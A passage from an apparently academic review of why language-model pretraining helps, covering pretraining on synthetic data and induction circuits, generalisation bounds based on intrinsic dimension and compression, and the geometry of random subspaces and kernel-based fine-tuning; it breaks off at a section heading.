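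The row for an equal amount of Wikipedia is harder for the theorems to explain. Wikipedia is much less relevant than the dataset's own text, yet pretraining on it gave about two-thirds of the gain from that text on AG News, four-fifths on QQP and all of it on MNLI. Pretraining on one of the ten datasets and fine-tuning on another also gave more than half of the gain from the standard model in 88% of cases. The theorems state upper limits on error, so these results don't contradict them, but the theorems give no reason to expect such results either. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the pretraining objective itself accounts for much of the gain, either by teaching general habits of processing language or by leaving the weights in a state from which fine-tuning goes better.

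Some tasks did need the larger corpus. On SWAG, where the model chooses the most sensible continuation of a scene, RoBERTa-base scored 28.0% without pretraining, 45.2% with the task's own text and 70.4% with books and Wikipedia. Krishna and colleagues note that very large models' ability to do tasks without any training examples clearly suggests that they carry over knowledge from their corpora. Pretraining on a task's own text also requires a lot of that text, so their results are little evidence about a site with a few hundred reviews.

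### Brackets and cellular automata

If the objective matters more than the text, the training data may not need to be language. In pre-pretraining, researchers briefly train a network on artificial sequences before ordinary pretraining on text. They usually then discard the word vectors and output layer, which are specific to the artificial vocabulary, and keep the other weights.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, trained a language model on 164 million tokens of sequences generated from a grid, then on up to 98 billion tokens of text. The grid has 12 by 12 cells, each holding one of ten values. At every step, a small neural network with random weights computes each cell's next value from its current value and those of its eight neighbours. Each sequence records successive grids and uses a new random network, so the language model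 can predict later grids only by working out the rule from earlier ones.

Models with 1.6 and 3 billion parameters that first trained on automata ended with a perplexity 4–6% lower than models trained on text alone, and needed 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens to reach the same level. Because perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy in nats, a 6% reduction means that the loss falls by about 0.06 nats per token. Training first on automata even helped more than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text. The effect on other tasks was smaller. On school mathematics problems, the share solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

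Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, report similar savings from sequences generated by formal languages and simple algorithms. When these made up 0.1–0.3% of the training data, their models reached the usual loss with 55% of the ordinary web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics.

A model cannot learn from an automaton how often ":)" follows a favourable review, but pretraining on text comes afterwards, and the benefit shows up as a lower loss on text. Theorem 4.1 applies no matter how training lowered the loss, so the sentence-completion account is consistent with the result but cannot explain it. Two separate effects seem to be at work, and a model can benefit from both. Training on text teaches the probabilities of words, and almost any structured training can also put the weights in a state from which later training goes faster.

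*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) reports that a model can get better at predicting natural data without training on any, and attributes this to patterns common to many kinds of sequences. It presents its method as a way to isolate those patterns, not as a replacement for natural data.

### An early gain traced to one circuit

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, trained a 127-million-parameter network on one corpus, replaced its tokeniser, word vectors and output layer, and then trained it on English. After 10 million words of English, a network first trained on other English text had up to 45% lower perplexity than one started from random weights. Training first on German lowered perplexity by 35% and on Turkish by 37%, so most of the gain did not depend on knowing English. Training first on bracket sequences lowered it by 11%.

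Most of the gain came from an induction circuit, a group of components that completes repeated patterns. Given "a b c a b", the circuit predicts "c". One attention head copies the identity of each token into the next position. At the second "b", a head in a later layer attends to an earlier position whose preceding token was "b". That position holds "c", so the head raises the probability of "c". This works for any tokens, including ones that the first corpus did not contain.

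To test whether the circuit caused the gain, Fittschen and colleagues copied it, along with the network's whole first layer, into otherwise random weights. After 30 million words of English, the copy recovered 79% of the gain, against 37% when they copied the first layer and six random heads. Randomising the same parts of the pretrained network left 6% of the gain. They then wrote a circuit by hand, using a few measurements of the trained one but none of its weights. The network with this circuit reached a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 after the full first phase and 88.4 with no first phase.

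The advantage lasted only until the other network learned the circuit, which took 15 to 30 million words. After 300 million words, less than a tenth of BERT's corpus, the gain from pretraining on English was about 1%. Pretraining on bracket sequences, which had not produced an induction circuit, was then ahead by 3%, and the experiments do not explain why.

The hidden-variable theorems explain little of this kind of gain, because they assume a network that already predicts accurately. The induction circuit is a procedure for using the context, and theorems about a finished network leave out the training needed to learn such a procedure.

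### Whether the gains last

Other attempts to reproduce the benefits of artificial sequences have had mixed results. Michael Hu and colleagues reported in 2025 that training first on bracket sequences let a model with a billion parameters reach its usual loss with a third fewer tokens. Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026), in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, repeated the experiment in six European languages. For their smallest models, they tried 48 combinations of language, bracket type and tokeniser, with three random seeds each. Twenty combinations gained in all three runs, six lost in all three, and the other 22 gained in some runs and lost in others.

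Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, reproduced one of the cellular-automaton experiments and found a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. They then reduced the scale of the random initial word vectors from 1 to 0.02. This improved the model trained on text alone by 9.0%, and with these better starting weights, pretraining on the automata no longer made a difference.

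With the best starting weights for each method, pretraining on brackets and automata still helped when the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not when it had a billion. When total computation was the same, no artificial data lowered the loss more than text did, even when the model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens of text. The models also forgot the artificial sequences as soon as training on text began.

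*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for a lasting benefit. The study trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens and measured their average score on ten downstream tests. A 3-billion-parameter model that began with bracket sequences scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text, while one without them scored 62.0 after 84 billion. Spending the same short first phase on ordinary text hardly changed the scores. Brackets also consistently improved how well the models repeated a list from earlier in the text, but not how well they judged grammar. A task of deleting duplicate tokens, which does not require finding a particular earlier position, lowered the average by 7.2 points.

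Yamaguchi and colleagues ran most configurations only once, and Stern and colleagues point out that they did not vary the starting weights. Their largest models are several times bigger than those of Stern and colleagues, which had at most 881 million parameters. Both findings could be correct, since Yamaguchi and colleagues claim better downstream scores, not a lower loss. Brackets would then be another case where models with similar loss differ in usefulness, although Stern and colleagues mostly found no difference in average downstream scores either.

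### Longer sums and larger mazes

The results hardest to explain under both accounts come from tasks with no obvious connection to the text. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied length generalisation, the ability to solve longer problems than those in training. One task was adding numbers with their digits reversed, so that 47 + 85 = 132 becomes 74 + 58 = 231 and the carrying runs from left to right. The other was finding the shortest path through a maze, given a list of which points connect.

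Researchers fine-tuned versions of SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model, saved between 160,000 and 2.56 million steps of pretraining, on short reversed addition and maze problems. Versions saved later in pretraining were better at solving longer problems of both kinds. Before fine-tuning, the model's accuracy on reversed addition was close to zero. The maze task was completely new to it, because the researchers added new tokens for the points of the maze.

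This is not a natural task. The true next-word probabilities of web text carry no information about tokens that never occur in it, so no linear function of them gives the path, and γ is zero because the corpus contains no such problems. The shortest path is also not a hidden variable that shaped the text. Lower pretraining loss went with better results here, as both accounts would suggest, but their proofs do not apply.

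The corpus may have contained something relevant after all. SmolLM's training data includes program code, and Cai and colleagues show that practice on one task can extend another. Networks trained from scratch on additions of up to 16 digits failed on longer ones. When networks also practised adding digits without carrying and marking where carries occur, on numbers of up to 32 digits, some of them could do the longer additions too. Practice at copying the first number, an unrelated task of the same length, did not help. The results varied a lot between random seeds, but they make it plausible that pretraining supplies practice in parts of a procedure. If so, the useful content of the text would be the operations a model needs to predict it, which neither account includes.

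The low-dimension account is compatible with this because it assumes nothing about text. A small adjustment to the pretrained weights might be enough to produce a maze solver, and the adjustment needed might shrink as pretraining continues. Measuring d90 on the maze task for each saved version of SmolLM would test this directly.

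## What generalisation bounds from intrinsic dimension prove

The low-dimension account relies on a generalisation bound to explain learning from few labels. Such a bound is an upper limit on a model's error on new data, given its error on the training data. Aghajanyan and colleagues derive their bound from d, the number of trained parameters. The proof has two steps and applies directly to the dimensions they measured.

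### From one classifier to many

Suppose the film site already had a classifier before it collected any labels, and then tried it on m labelled reviews drawn at random. Luck can make the classifier look better than it is, but Hoeffding's inequality limits how much. The probability that its true error rate exceeds its error rate on the sample by t or more is at most

exp(−2mt²).

With 3,700 reviews and t = 0.02, this is about 0.05, so a sample of that size nearly always gives the error to within 2 percentage points.

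Training breaks this argument, because the site then chooses the classifier after seeing the reviews. If a million people guess the labels of 20 reviews by tossing coins, about one of them will get all 20 right, but that record is no evidence that the person will do better than chance on the next review. To repair the argument, we bound the probability that any classifier the site could have chosen looks much better than it is. If there are N such classifiers, this probability is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, which gives a bound of N·exp(−2mt²), called a union bound.

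A model trained in a subspace consists of d numbers. If a computer stores each in b bits, there are at most 2^(bd) such models. Setting 2^(bd)·exp(−2mt²) equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for t gives the result. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of these models satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((bd ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

The square root term is the largest gap the bound allows between training and true error. It does not depend on the total number of weights. If it depended on all 355 million weights of RoBERTa-Large, at 32 bits each, the gap for 3,700 examples would be about 1,000.

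### Pretrained weights as a free ingredient

Aghajanyan and colleagues derive their version of the bound, a gap of order √(d/m), from a theorem in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2018). The theorem applies when a simpler network can imitate a trained one on the training examples. If the simpler network has q parameters with r possible values each, its gap is of order √(q log r / m). Its description may also use a "helper string", which can be anything fixed before looking at the training sample and does not increase the bound.

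Arora and colleagues mostly intended the helper string to hold random numbers, such as a network's initial weights. Aghajanyan and colleagues put the pretrained weights in it, along with the random seed for the projection. This formalises the example of the partner who already has RoBERTa-Large and needs only 207 more numbers.

The notation √(d/m) omits a constant that depends on the number of bits used to store each number. At 32 bits, the constant is about 3.3, so for d = 207 and 3,700 examples the bound on the generalisation gap is 0.79, not the more useful 0.24 given by √(d/m) alone.

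### The bound with the measured dimensions

The table gives the gap for RoBERTa-Large with δ = 0.05. It uses the d90 values measured with SAID, which are 207 on MRPC (about 3,700 training pairs) and 774 on QQP (about 363,000).

| Bits per number | Gap on MRPC | Gap on QQP |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

The MRPC bound is vacuous at both of the usual precisions. At 16 bits, it allows a model with no training errors to be wrong on 56% of new pairs, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. For the bound to guarantee a gap below 0.5 between training and test error, the description must be shorter than about 0.72 bits per labelled example, which for MRPC means fewer than 13 bits per number.

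Random guessing is also too weak a baseline, because always answering "yes" on MRPC is wrong only 32% of the time. A model that meets the 90% standard can be wrong on about 18% of held-out pairs. If its training error is similar, the gap in the bound must be below 0.14 to guarantee that the model beats the constant answer. Even storing each of the 207 numbers in a single bit gives a gap of 0.14.

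On QQP the bound guarantees a lower error than always answering "no", though only narrowly. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), the benchmark collection that includes both tasks, reports that 63% of QQP's question pairs do not match, so always answering "no" is wrong 37% of the time. If full fine-tuning gets 90% right, the standard allows an error of 19%. Adding the gap gives 34% at 32 bits and 30% at 16. The guarantee doesn't cover QQP's official test set, because the bound assumes that training and new examples come from the same source, and the test set has a different mix of labels from the training set.

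With the film site's 32 labelled reviews, the bound guarantees a gap under 0.5 only if the description is shorter than 19 bits, which is less than one ordinary 32-bit number. The theorem therefore does not help explain how RoBERTa-base reached 89% on film reviews from about 32 labels.

### Shorter descriptions

The lower rows of the table are hypothetical, since Aghajanyan and colleagues did not round their 207 numbers that coarsely. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) worked out how to do such coarse rounding for image classifiers in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*. They train in a random subspace and round every number to one of a handful of values, which training also chooses. An arithmetic code then uses fewer bits for the common values than for the rare ones.

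A variable-length code needs a slightly more general bound, which gives each model h its own share P(h) of the failure probability rather than an equal one. The shares must be fixed in advance and add up to at most 1. The union bound works as before, with ln(1/P(h)) replacing bd ln 2. A model with a code of C bits can get a share of roughly 2^(−C), and marking where the code ends adds about 2 ln C to ln(1/P(h)). Listing the permitted values takes 16 bits each. For 207 numbers with five permitted values, the whole description is at most 603 bits by Lotfi and colleagues' formula, and the MRPC gap is at most 0.24, provided the rounded model still fits the training pairs.

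PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a random choice among good models. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the KL divergence between the distribution of models after training and the distribution fixed beforehand. If a thousand neighbouring settings would work about equally well, the description need not specify which one training reached, so it is about 10 bits shorter.

### Which models the bound covers

Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the weights, so the model it produces is not among the 2^(bd) models in the proof. Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to future work to show that ordinary training in effect stays in a low-dimensional space. Arora and colleagues' theorem is similarly limited, because it covers only the compressed network. The guarantee would extend to the original network only if the two had similar losses on all possible inputs, not just the training examples.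 With d90, the subspace model has to reach only 90% of the fully fine-tuned model's score, so those two models are known to differ.

Choosing d after looking at the results is a smaller problem. Since d90 is the smallest value, out of 100 candidates, that met the standard, the union bound must include the models for all 100. That adds less than 7 bits to a description of 6,624 bits. Trying several learning rates for each d doesn't loosen the bound, because the bound holds for every model in the set, however training found it.

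A held-out test set is a much better way to estimate a model's error than these bounds. With MRPC's 1,700 test pairs, Hoeffding's inequality alone gives the error to within 3 points. Arora and colleagues also concede this, and hope that bounds will instead help to identify what makes trained networks generalise.

### Pretrained weights that have seen the answers

The union bound applies only to a set of models that could be listed before drawing the sample. Every model in the set includes the pretrained weights, so those weights must be independent of the sample.

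A model that had memorised MRPC's training pairs and their answers during pretraining might need only one extra 32-bit number to reproduce the answers. Its training error would be zero, and the formula with d = 1 would give a gap of 0.06. But on new pairs the model could do no better than one that always gives the same answer, in which case the formula would be false.

This kind of leak is called contamination. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) distinguishes exposure to a benchmark's texts from exposure to its labels, which is more harmful. Exposure to the texts alone violates the condition, since a model may do better on sentences it has seen than on new ones. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) searched the web corpus C4 for exact copies of GLUE's test inputs and found from under 2% to over 50% of them, depending on the task. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) looked for 82 test sets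 in four corpora, counting an example only if all its input fields appeared in one document, and did not find 67 of them.

These searches do not show that the figures 207 and 774 are affected. They covered test examples, whereas the bound depends on the training sample, and RoBERTa's corpus was not C4. But MRPC's sentences come from online news and QQP's questions from a public website, so a web corpus could easily include them. The film site can avoid the problem by labelling reviews written after the model's release.

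### The dimension is an input

The bound implies a small generalisation gap when d is low, but it does not explain why d is low. If d90 had turned out to be 200 million, the bound would still hold but would be too loose to be useful.

Lotfi and colleagues bound the error of a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, at 58.2% when training starts from random weights and 35.1% when it starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet. They note that the second bound constrains only the adaptation and does not explain the pretrained network. In the extreme case, where pretraining alone produces a model that can do the task, the adaptation needs almost no description, and the bound amounts to testing a finished model on fresh data.

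Aghajanyan and colleagues also found that, among the models they saved while pretraining RoBERTa-Base, those with a lower d90 had higher held-out accuracy and a smaller relative gap. The relative gap is the difference between training and held-out accuracy, divided by the held-out error. The models all came from one pretraining run, and later ones were better in many ways, so the correlation can't show that the lower dimension caused these results.

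*Position* (2025), an audit of generalisation measures, criticises the 2022 compression bounds more sharply. Ordinary networks often have almost no training error, whereas a tight compression bound may come from a compressed network with a large training error. The bound then arguably measures the quality of the compression scheme and doesn't explain why the original network generalises. The same objection applies to d90, since it also allows a model that performs worse than the original. The audit also found that the KL term hardly changed with the size of the training set, although a good measure should reflect how more data changes the learning problem. This is less of a problem for the low-dimension account, because it treats the length of the description as a property of the task.

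### Bounds for fine-tuned language models

Compression bounds have since become informative for some fine-tuned language models. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model by training 30,000 numbers, which a fixed random projection turned into the entries of LoRA matrices. On QQP, the error bound was 35.3% starting from the pretrained weights and 71.7% starting from random ones. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, the bounds were 38.9% and 53.4%.

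The paper counts its bounds for pretrained models as non-vacuous because they are below 50%, the error rate of random guessing. On QQP, however, the bound beats always answering "no" by less than 2 points, and CoLA's classes are also unbalanced. The comparison between bounds with and without pretraining is more convincing, since it isolates what pretraining contributed.

The CoLA result also shows that the limit on the gap depends on how many bits it takes to describe the numbers. CoLA has only 8,500 training sentences, so a total bound of 38.9% allows a description of at most about 3,700 bits. That is an eighth of a bit for each of the 30,000 numbers, which is possible only if rounding gave nearly all of them the same value. A large d with very repetitive values can therefore take fewer bits to describe than a small d at full precision.

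The tightest results for language models come from much larger training sets. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, adapted Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to four kinds of task whose answers a program can check: mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a LoRA version without limiting its size. They then trained a tiny version to imitate it, using the method Morris and colleagues had used to train just 13 numbers. The tiny version had 16 trainable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in all, each rounded to one of five values. Its description took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. The size of the first version does not affect the bound, because only the final model needs a description.

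A model that writes its answers word by word adds a second source of chance, because it can answer the same question correctly one time and incorrectly the next. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers used to choose each word as part of the input, so the answer is a fixed function of the question and those numbers. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to both sources of chance. With 64 answers per question, the extra uncertainty was negligible.

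The resulting accuracy guarantees were 6 to 11 points below the tiny model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the unadapted model's. They are possible because the four training sets are large, with between 439,000 and 2.5 million examples. With only MRPC's 3,700 examples, the shortest of the four descriptions would still leave a gap of 0.57. Ordinary LoRA gave vacuous bounds even at rank 1.

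Zhu and colleagues note that the guarantee fails when new questions come from a different source and that nobody has shown such compression to work on much larger models. Another limitation is possible contamination, because their general-knowledge data includes public benchmarks such as MMLU and ARC, which a model released in 2026 may well have seen during pretraining.

With few labels, optimising a text prompt is more promising than optimising weights. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 take 156 bits to encode if P(h) treats all tokens as equally likely, which gives a gap of 0.75 with 100 examples. If a better choice of P(h) reduced this to 3 bits per token, the gap would be 0.35. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses more informative distributions to obtain non-vacuous bounds for optimised prompts. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses a method other than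 compression and reports reasonably tight bounds for a classification head on Gemma models that labels tweets as hateful or not.

### Bounds on pretraining itself

Other results bound the word-prediction loss on new text. Their proofs can't treat the pretrained weights as given, because those weights are what must be described. Lotfi and colleagues (2023) started from random weights, treated each document as one example, and trained GPT-2 networks entirely through the projection into LoRA matrices. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so they mixed a small uniform probability into every prediction to give it one.

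For the 124-million-parameter network, the bound was 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing tokens uniformly at random. It was the first non-vacuous bound for language model pretraining. However, the compressed network often produced ungrammatical text, and its measured loss was 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for the same network trained normally.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats tokens instead of documents as the data points. Tokens in a text depend on one another, so the bound replaces Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independence, with Azuma's, a related inequality for sequences. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the bound remains informative even when a model takes billions of bits to describe, so rounding the weights of existing models compressed them enough. LLaMA2-7B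 at 2 bits per weight has a bound of 4.28 bits per token, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The guarantee is narrower, however, because it covers new next words after the contexts in the sample but not new contexts.

In this comparison the bound got looser with size, reaching 6.39 bits for the 70-billion-parameter model. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) derives a bound that improves with size when the training text grows in step with the model. The ratio of parameters to tokens then stays roughly constant, while the variance of the loss and the damage from rounding shrink. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the internal features a model uses instead of its weights. Its bound for GPT-2 Small is 14.84 bits, slightly better than guessing, when the features are measured on 200,000 samples. The bound is vacuous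 when they are measured on 32,000.

The sentence-completion and hidden-variable accounts both assume that a model predicts new text well. Bounds of this kind could in principle justify that assumption, but they are still much too loose. The token-level bound for the smallest GPT-2 model is 7.61 bits, about 3 bits above the measured loss of a normally trained network of that size. Even in its most favourable case, Theorem 4.1 requires an excess loss below 0.005 nats, which is several hundred times smaller than that 3-bit gap.

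## Why a small random subspace can contain a good solution

The generalisation bound needs a low dimension but doesn't explain why the dimension would be low, and the measured dimensions are surprisingly low. On MRPC, a plain random projection into RoBERTa-Large's 355 million weights reached the 90% standard with 322 trained numbers. A random subspace that small almost never comes near any particular point. On average, moving from the pretrained weights to the best point in the subspace reduces the distance to the fully fine-tuned weights by less than a millionth. Training in the subspace therefore can't be finding the same solution as full fine-tuning. There must be many other good settings of the weights, spread so widely that a random subspace contains one.

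There are two mathematical accounts of how this could happen, one based on the shape of the region of good weights and the other on the gradients of the pretrained model.

### Subspaces that hit and subspaces that miss

Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*, trained image networks with 20,000 to 270,000 weights in random subspaces of many sizes, with new random directions for each run. For a given target loss, nearly every run failed below a certain subspace dimension, which they call the threshold training dimension, and nearly every run succeeded above it. A stricter target raised the threshold, but training the whole network for 4, 8 or 16 steps before drawing the subspace generally lowered it for strict targets.

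To explain the threshold, Larsen and colleagues consider the low-loss region, which contains every setting of the weights whose loss is at or below the target. Each direction from the starting weights corresponds to a point on a unit sphere around them, and some of these directions lead into the region. A subspace through the starting weights meets the region exactly when it contains one of those directions. They compare choosing a random subspace to looking at a random spot in the night sky and hoping to see the moon, which is more likely the closer the moon is.

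The size of the marked set is its Gaussian width w. Draw a vector g of D independent standard normal numbers, one for each weight, find the marked direction x with the largest inner product g·x, and average that largest value over many draws:

w = average over g of max g·x, with the maximum over all marked directions x.

If every direction is marked, the best x points along g, and the inner product is the length of g, about √D, so w² is about D. If the marked directions fill a k-dimensional subspace, w² is about k, so w² roughly measures how many dimensions the marked directions fill.

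Gordon's escape theorem, from 1988, concerns a random subspace of dimension d. Write k = D − d. If k is greater than w², the probability that the subspace misses every marked direction is at least

1 − 3.5 exp(−(k/√(k+1) − w)²/18).

A random subspace with far fewer than D − w² dimensions therefore almost always misses the marked set. If the set is also convex, in a sense suited to spheres, a subspace with far more than D − w² dimensions almost always hits it, so the threshold is D − w². In Li and colleagues' problem with 1,000 parameters and ten conditions, the solutions fill 990 dimensions, so w² is about 990 and the threshold is about 10, which matches the number of conditions.

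Low-loss regions of neural networks are generally not convex, so the theorem gives only a condition under which random subspaces miss them, but that is enough to interpret a low measured dimension. If Fastfood behaves like a truly random projection, 322-dimensional subspaces could regularly succeed on RoBERTa-Large only if w² were at least 99.9% of 355 million. In that case, the region of good weights must be visible in almost every direction from the pretrained weights.

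With 355 million weights, the theorem rules out only subspaces that fall short of D − w² by about 330,000 dimensions, so it can't distinguish a threshold of 300 from one of 30,000. Real transitions are probably much sharper. Cheng and colleagues simulated a loss with 128 curved directions at sizes from 1,024 to 16,384 parameters. At every size, the success rate rose from 10% to 90% over about 12 subspace dimensions.

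### The quadratic case

Nobody can calculate w for a real language model, but there is a simple estimate for a bowl-shaped loss. Let xᵢ be the distance from the minimum along direction i, and let the loss be ½ Σ λᵢxᵢ², where λᵢ is the curvature in that direction. The region with loss at most ε is an ellipsoid with half-width

rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ)

in direction i. Steep directions are narrow and flat ones are wide.

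Suppose training starts at distance R from the minimum. Seen from there, a half-width of rᵢ across the line of sight takes up rᵢ/√(R² + rᵢ²) on the unit sphere. The squares of these numbers add up to a rough lower limit on w². Subtracting their sum from D gives an upper limit on the threshold:

threshold ≲ Σ R²/(R² + rᵢ²), with the sum over all D directions.

A direction much narrower than R adds nearly 1 to the sum, and a direction much wider than R adds nearly 0. If the other directions are wide enough, the threshold therefore depends on the number of narrow directions and hardly at all on the number of weights.

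For example, suppose a model has ten stiff directions with half-width 0.1 and a million flat ones with half-width 1,000, and training starts at distance 1. Each stiff direction adds 1/1.01 to the limit, so the ten together add 9.9. Each flat direction adds about a millionth, so the million together add about 1. The limit is therefore about 11 dimensions, although the model has a million and ten weights.

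A random direction in a million-dimensional space lies almost entirely along the flat directions, with a component of only about 0.001 along any one stiff direction. Training therefore has to move a long way through the flat directions to correct an error of 1 in the stiff ones. If the subspace has s dimensions beyond the ten it needs, the shortest correction has a length of about 1,000/√s. This length must fit within the half-width of the flat directions, so narrower flat directions require more spare dimensions.

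| Half-width of the million flat directions | Limit on the threshold |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 |
| 100 | 110 |
| 10 | 9,911 |

A million slightly curved directions can thus cost far more than ten steep ones.

If training starts at distance 0.1 instead of 1, the formula gives about 5 dimensions, but the true threshold is zero because every point within 0.1 of the minimum is already in the low-loss region. Larsen and colleagues note that the limit becomes looser as the starting point gets closer to the minimum. This makes the limit less useful for pretrained models, which presumably start close to good solutions.

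### The direction of the displacement

The formula uses the distance to the minimum but not the direction. Cheng and colleagues add the direction. Let Δᵢ be the part of the displacement from the starting point to the minimum that lies along direction i. For each candidate dimension d, they first find the number κ that satisfies

d = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ).

The lowest loss in a random d-dimensional subspace is then, on average, about

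½ Σ κλᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) · Δᵢ².

The predicted threshold is the smallest d for which this is at most ε. As d grows, κ falls, and so does the remaining loss in every direction. If we know only the distance and assume the worst possible direction, the prediction reduces to Larsen and colleagues' formula.

In the example with ten stiff directions and R = 1, the new formula again gives 11 if the displacement lies entirely along the stiff directions. If the displacement is spread evenly over all 1,000,010 directions, its component along the stiff ones is only about 0.003. The starting point is already in the low-loss region, so the threshold is zero. Two tasks can therefore have the same curvature and the same distance to a solution but very different intrinsic dimensions.

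Cheng and colleagues first tested this on artificial bowls. Changing only the direction of the displacement changed the measured threshold by a factor of up to 37, and the formula predicted the threshold with a median error of 0.45% and a maximum of 5.4%. On other artificial bowls, the formula based on distance alone gave a threshold up to 17.5 times too high. They then took the curvature from three small image networks, each with two starting points, and the errors were at most 0.91%.

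These tests calculated the best point in a random subspace of a bowl and did not train any networks. The bowl thresholds for two of the networks were 1,478 and 431 dimensions. When Cheng and colleagues trained those networks in random subspaces, training succeeded from about 939 dimensions in one and from 3,072 or 6,144 in the other, depending on the type of projection. The two tests define success differently, so they need not agree, but the small errors in the bowl tests are little evidence of how well the formula would predict real training. In a larger vision transformer, the formula matched an approximation of the curvature to within 0.8%, but a few checks with the exact curvature found no successes at the predicted dimension.

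For language models, there are no predictions to compare with measurements. Cheng and colleagues studied only one language model, a very small BERT fine-tuned on 8,000 sentences from SST-2. They kept the word embeddings fixed and adapted the other 413,314 weights. The transition came at 1,792 dimensions with one projection and 2,560 with another, about half a percent of the adapted weights. Two small image networks trained from scratch needed 14–32% of their weights. This difference fits the idea that pretraining makes the low-loss region easier to reach, but the tasks and training recipes also differed.

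Using the formula on a language model would also require estimating the displacement, and the most reliable way to do that is to solve the task first. The measured threshold also depends on the training method. In one image network, stochastic gradient descent with momentum (which carries part of each step over into the next) needed 1.6 to 2 times as many dimensions as AdamW, and changing the loss tolerance changed the thresholds by factors of 1.3 to 2.6. Values of d90 measured with different recipes may therefore differ considerably.

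The geometric account is also about reaching a low training loss, whereas d90 measures performance on held-out examples. Cheng and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image network with 11 million weights, and reached their target loss in a subspace of about 6,000 dimensions. The smallest subspace they report as matching the test accuracy of full training had about a million dimensions.

### Fine-tuning as a comparison of gradients

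Larsen and colleagues also replaced a small image network with its linear approximation around a good solution, and the threshold hardly changed. Malladi and colleagues use the same kind of approximation around the pretrained weights to explain why fine-tuning on a few dozen examples doesn't overfit.

Let f(x) be the model's score for a review x, such as the logit of "great" minus the logit of "terrible" in the blank of "It was ___". The gradient ∇f(x) lists how much the score would change per unit change in each weight. For RoBERTa-base, it has 125 million entries. The neural tangent kernel measures how similar two reviews are by the inner product of their gradients:

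K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

Suppose a model has three weights and two reviews have the gradients (1, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0), so K is 4. A training step that raises the first review's score might add 0.005 times that review's gradient, or (0.005, 0.01, 0), to the weights. The second review's score then rises by 2 × 0.005 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.02, which is 0.005 times K. Training on one review thus changes the scores of others in proportion to the kernel.

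If the gradients stay the same throughout fine-tuning, so does the kernel, and the fine-tuned score is

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ αᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with the sum over the labelled examples xᵢ.

f₀ is the pretrained model's score. Training on 32 reviews only has to set 32 coefficients αᵢ, however many weights the network has. That is still usually enough to fit random labels. For the classifier to work on new reviews, the kernel must be larger between reviews with the same sentiment than between reviews with opposite ones.

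Malladi and colleagues say that fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour if the change in the score is close to its linear approximation and the gradients stay close to those of the pretrained model. Mathematicians had proved that both conditions hold for infinitely wide networks that start from suitable random weights, but fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights.

### Natural tasks in very wide networks

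Malladi and colleagues adapt the notion of a natural task to pretrained models. They consider a series of wider and wider networks, all pretrained in the same way. A task with a given prompt is natural if the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output goes to zero for every example as the width grows. This means a sufficiently wide network solves the task almost perfectly with the prompt alone. For natural tasks, they prove that fine-tuning with the prompt shows kernel behaviour in the infinite-width limit. This happens because a network that already nearly solves the task needs only a small change, which hardly alters its gradients.

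This requirement is stronger than Saunshi and colleagues' definition, which lets a linear classifier choose its own weights for the words. Here the prompt and its label words must already give the right answer. A new classification layer with random weights can't do this, because its initial outputs are arbitrary however wide the network is.

Malladi and colleagues checked the assumption by comparing RoBERTa-base with the wider RoBERTa-large on nine tasks. The average derivative fell on four tasks, stayed the same on two and rose on three. On SST-2 it was 0.32 for both models, compared with about 0.5 for a model that gives both labels equal probability. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, because RoBERTa-large is also deeper, but it gives little support to the idea that the derivative goes to zero.

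### Results on fourteen tasks

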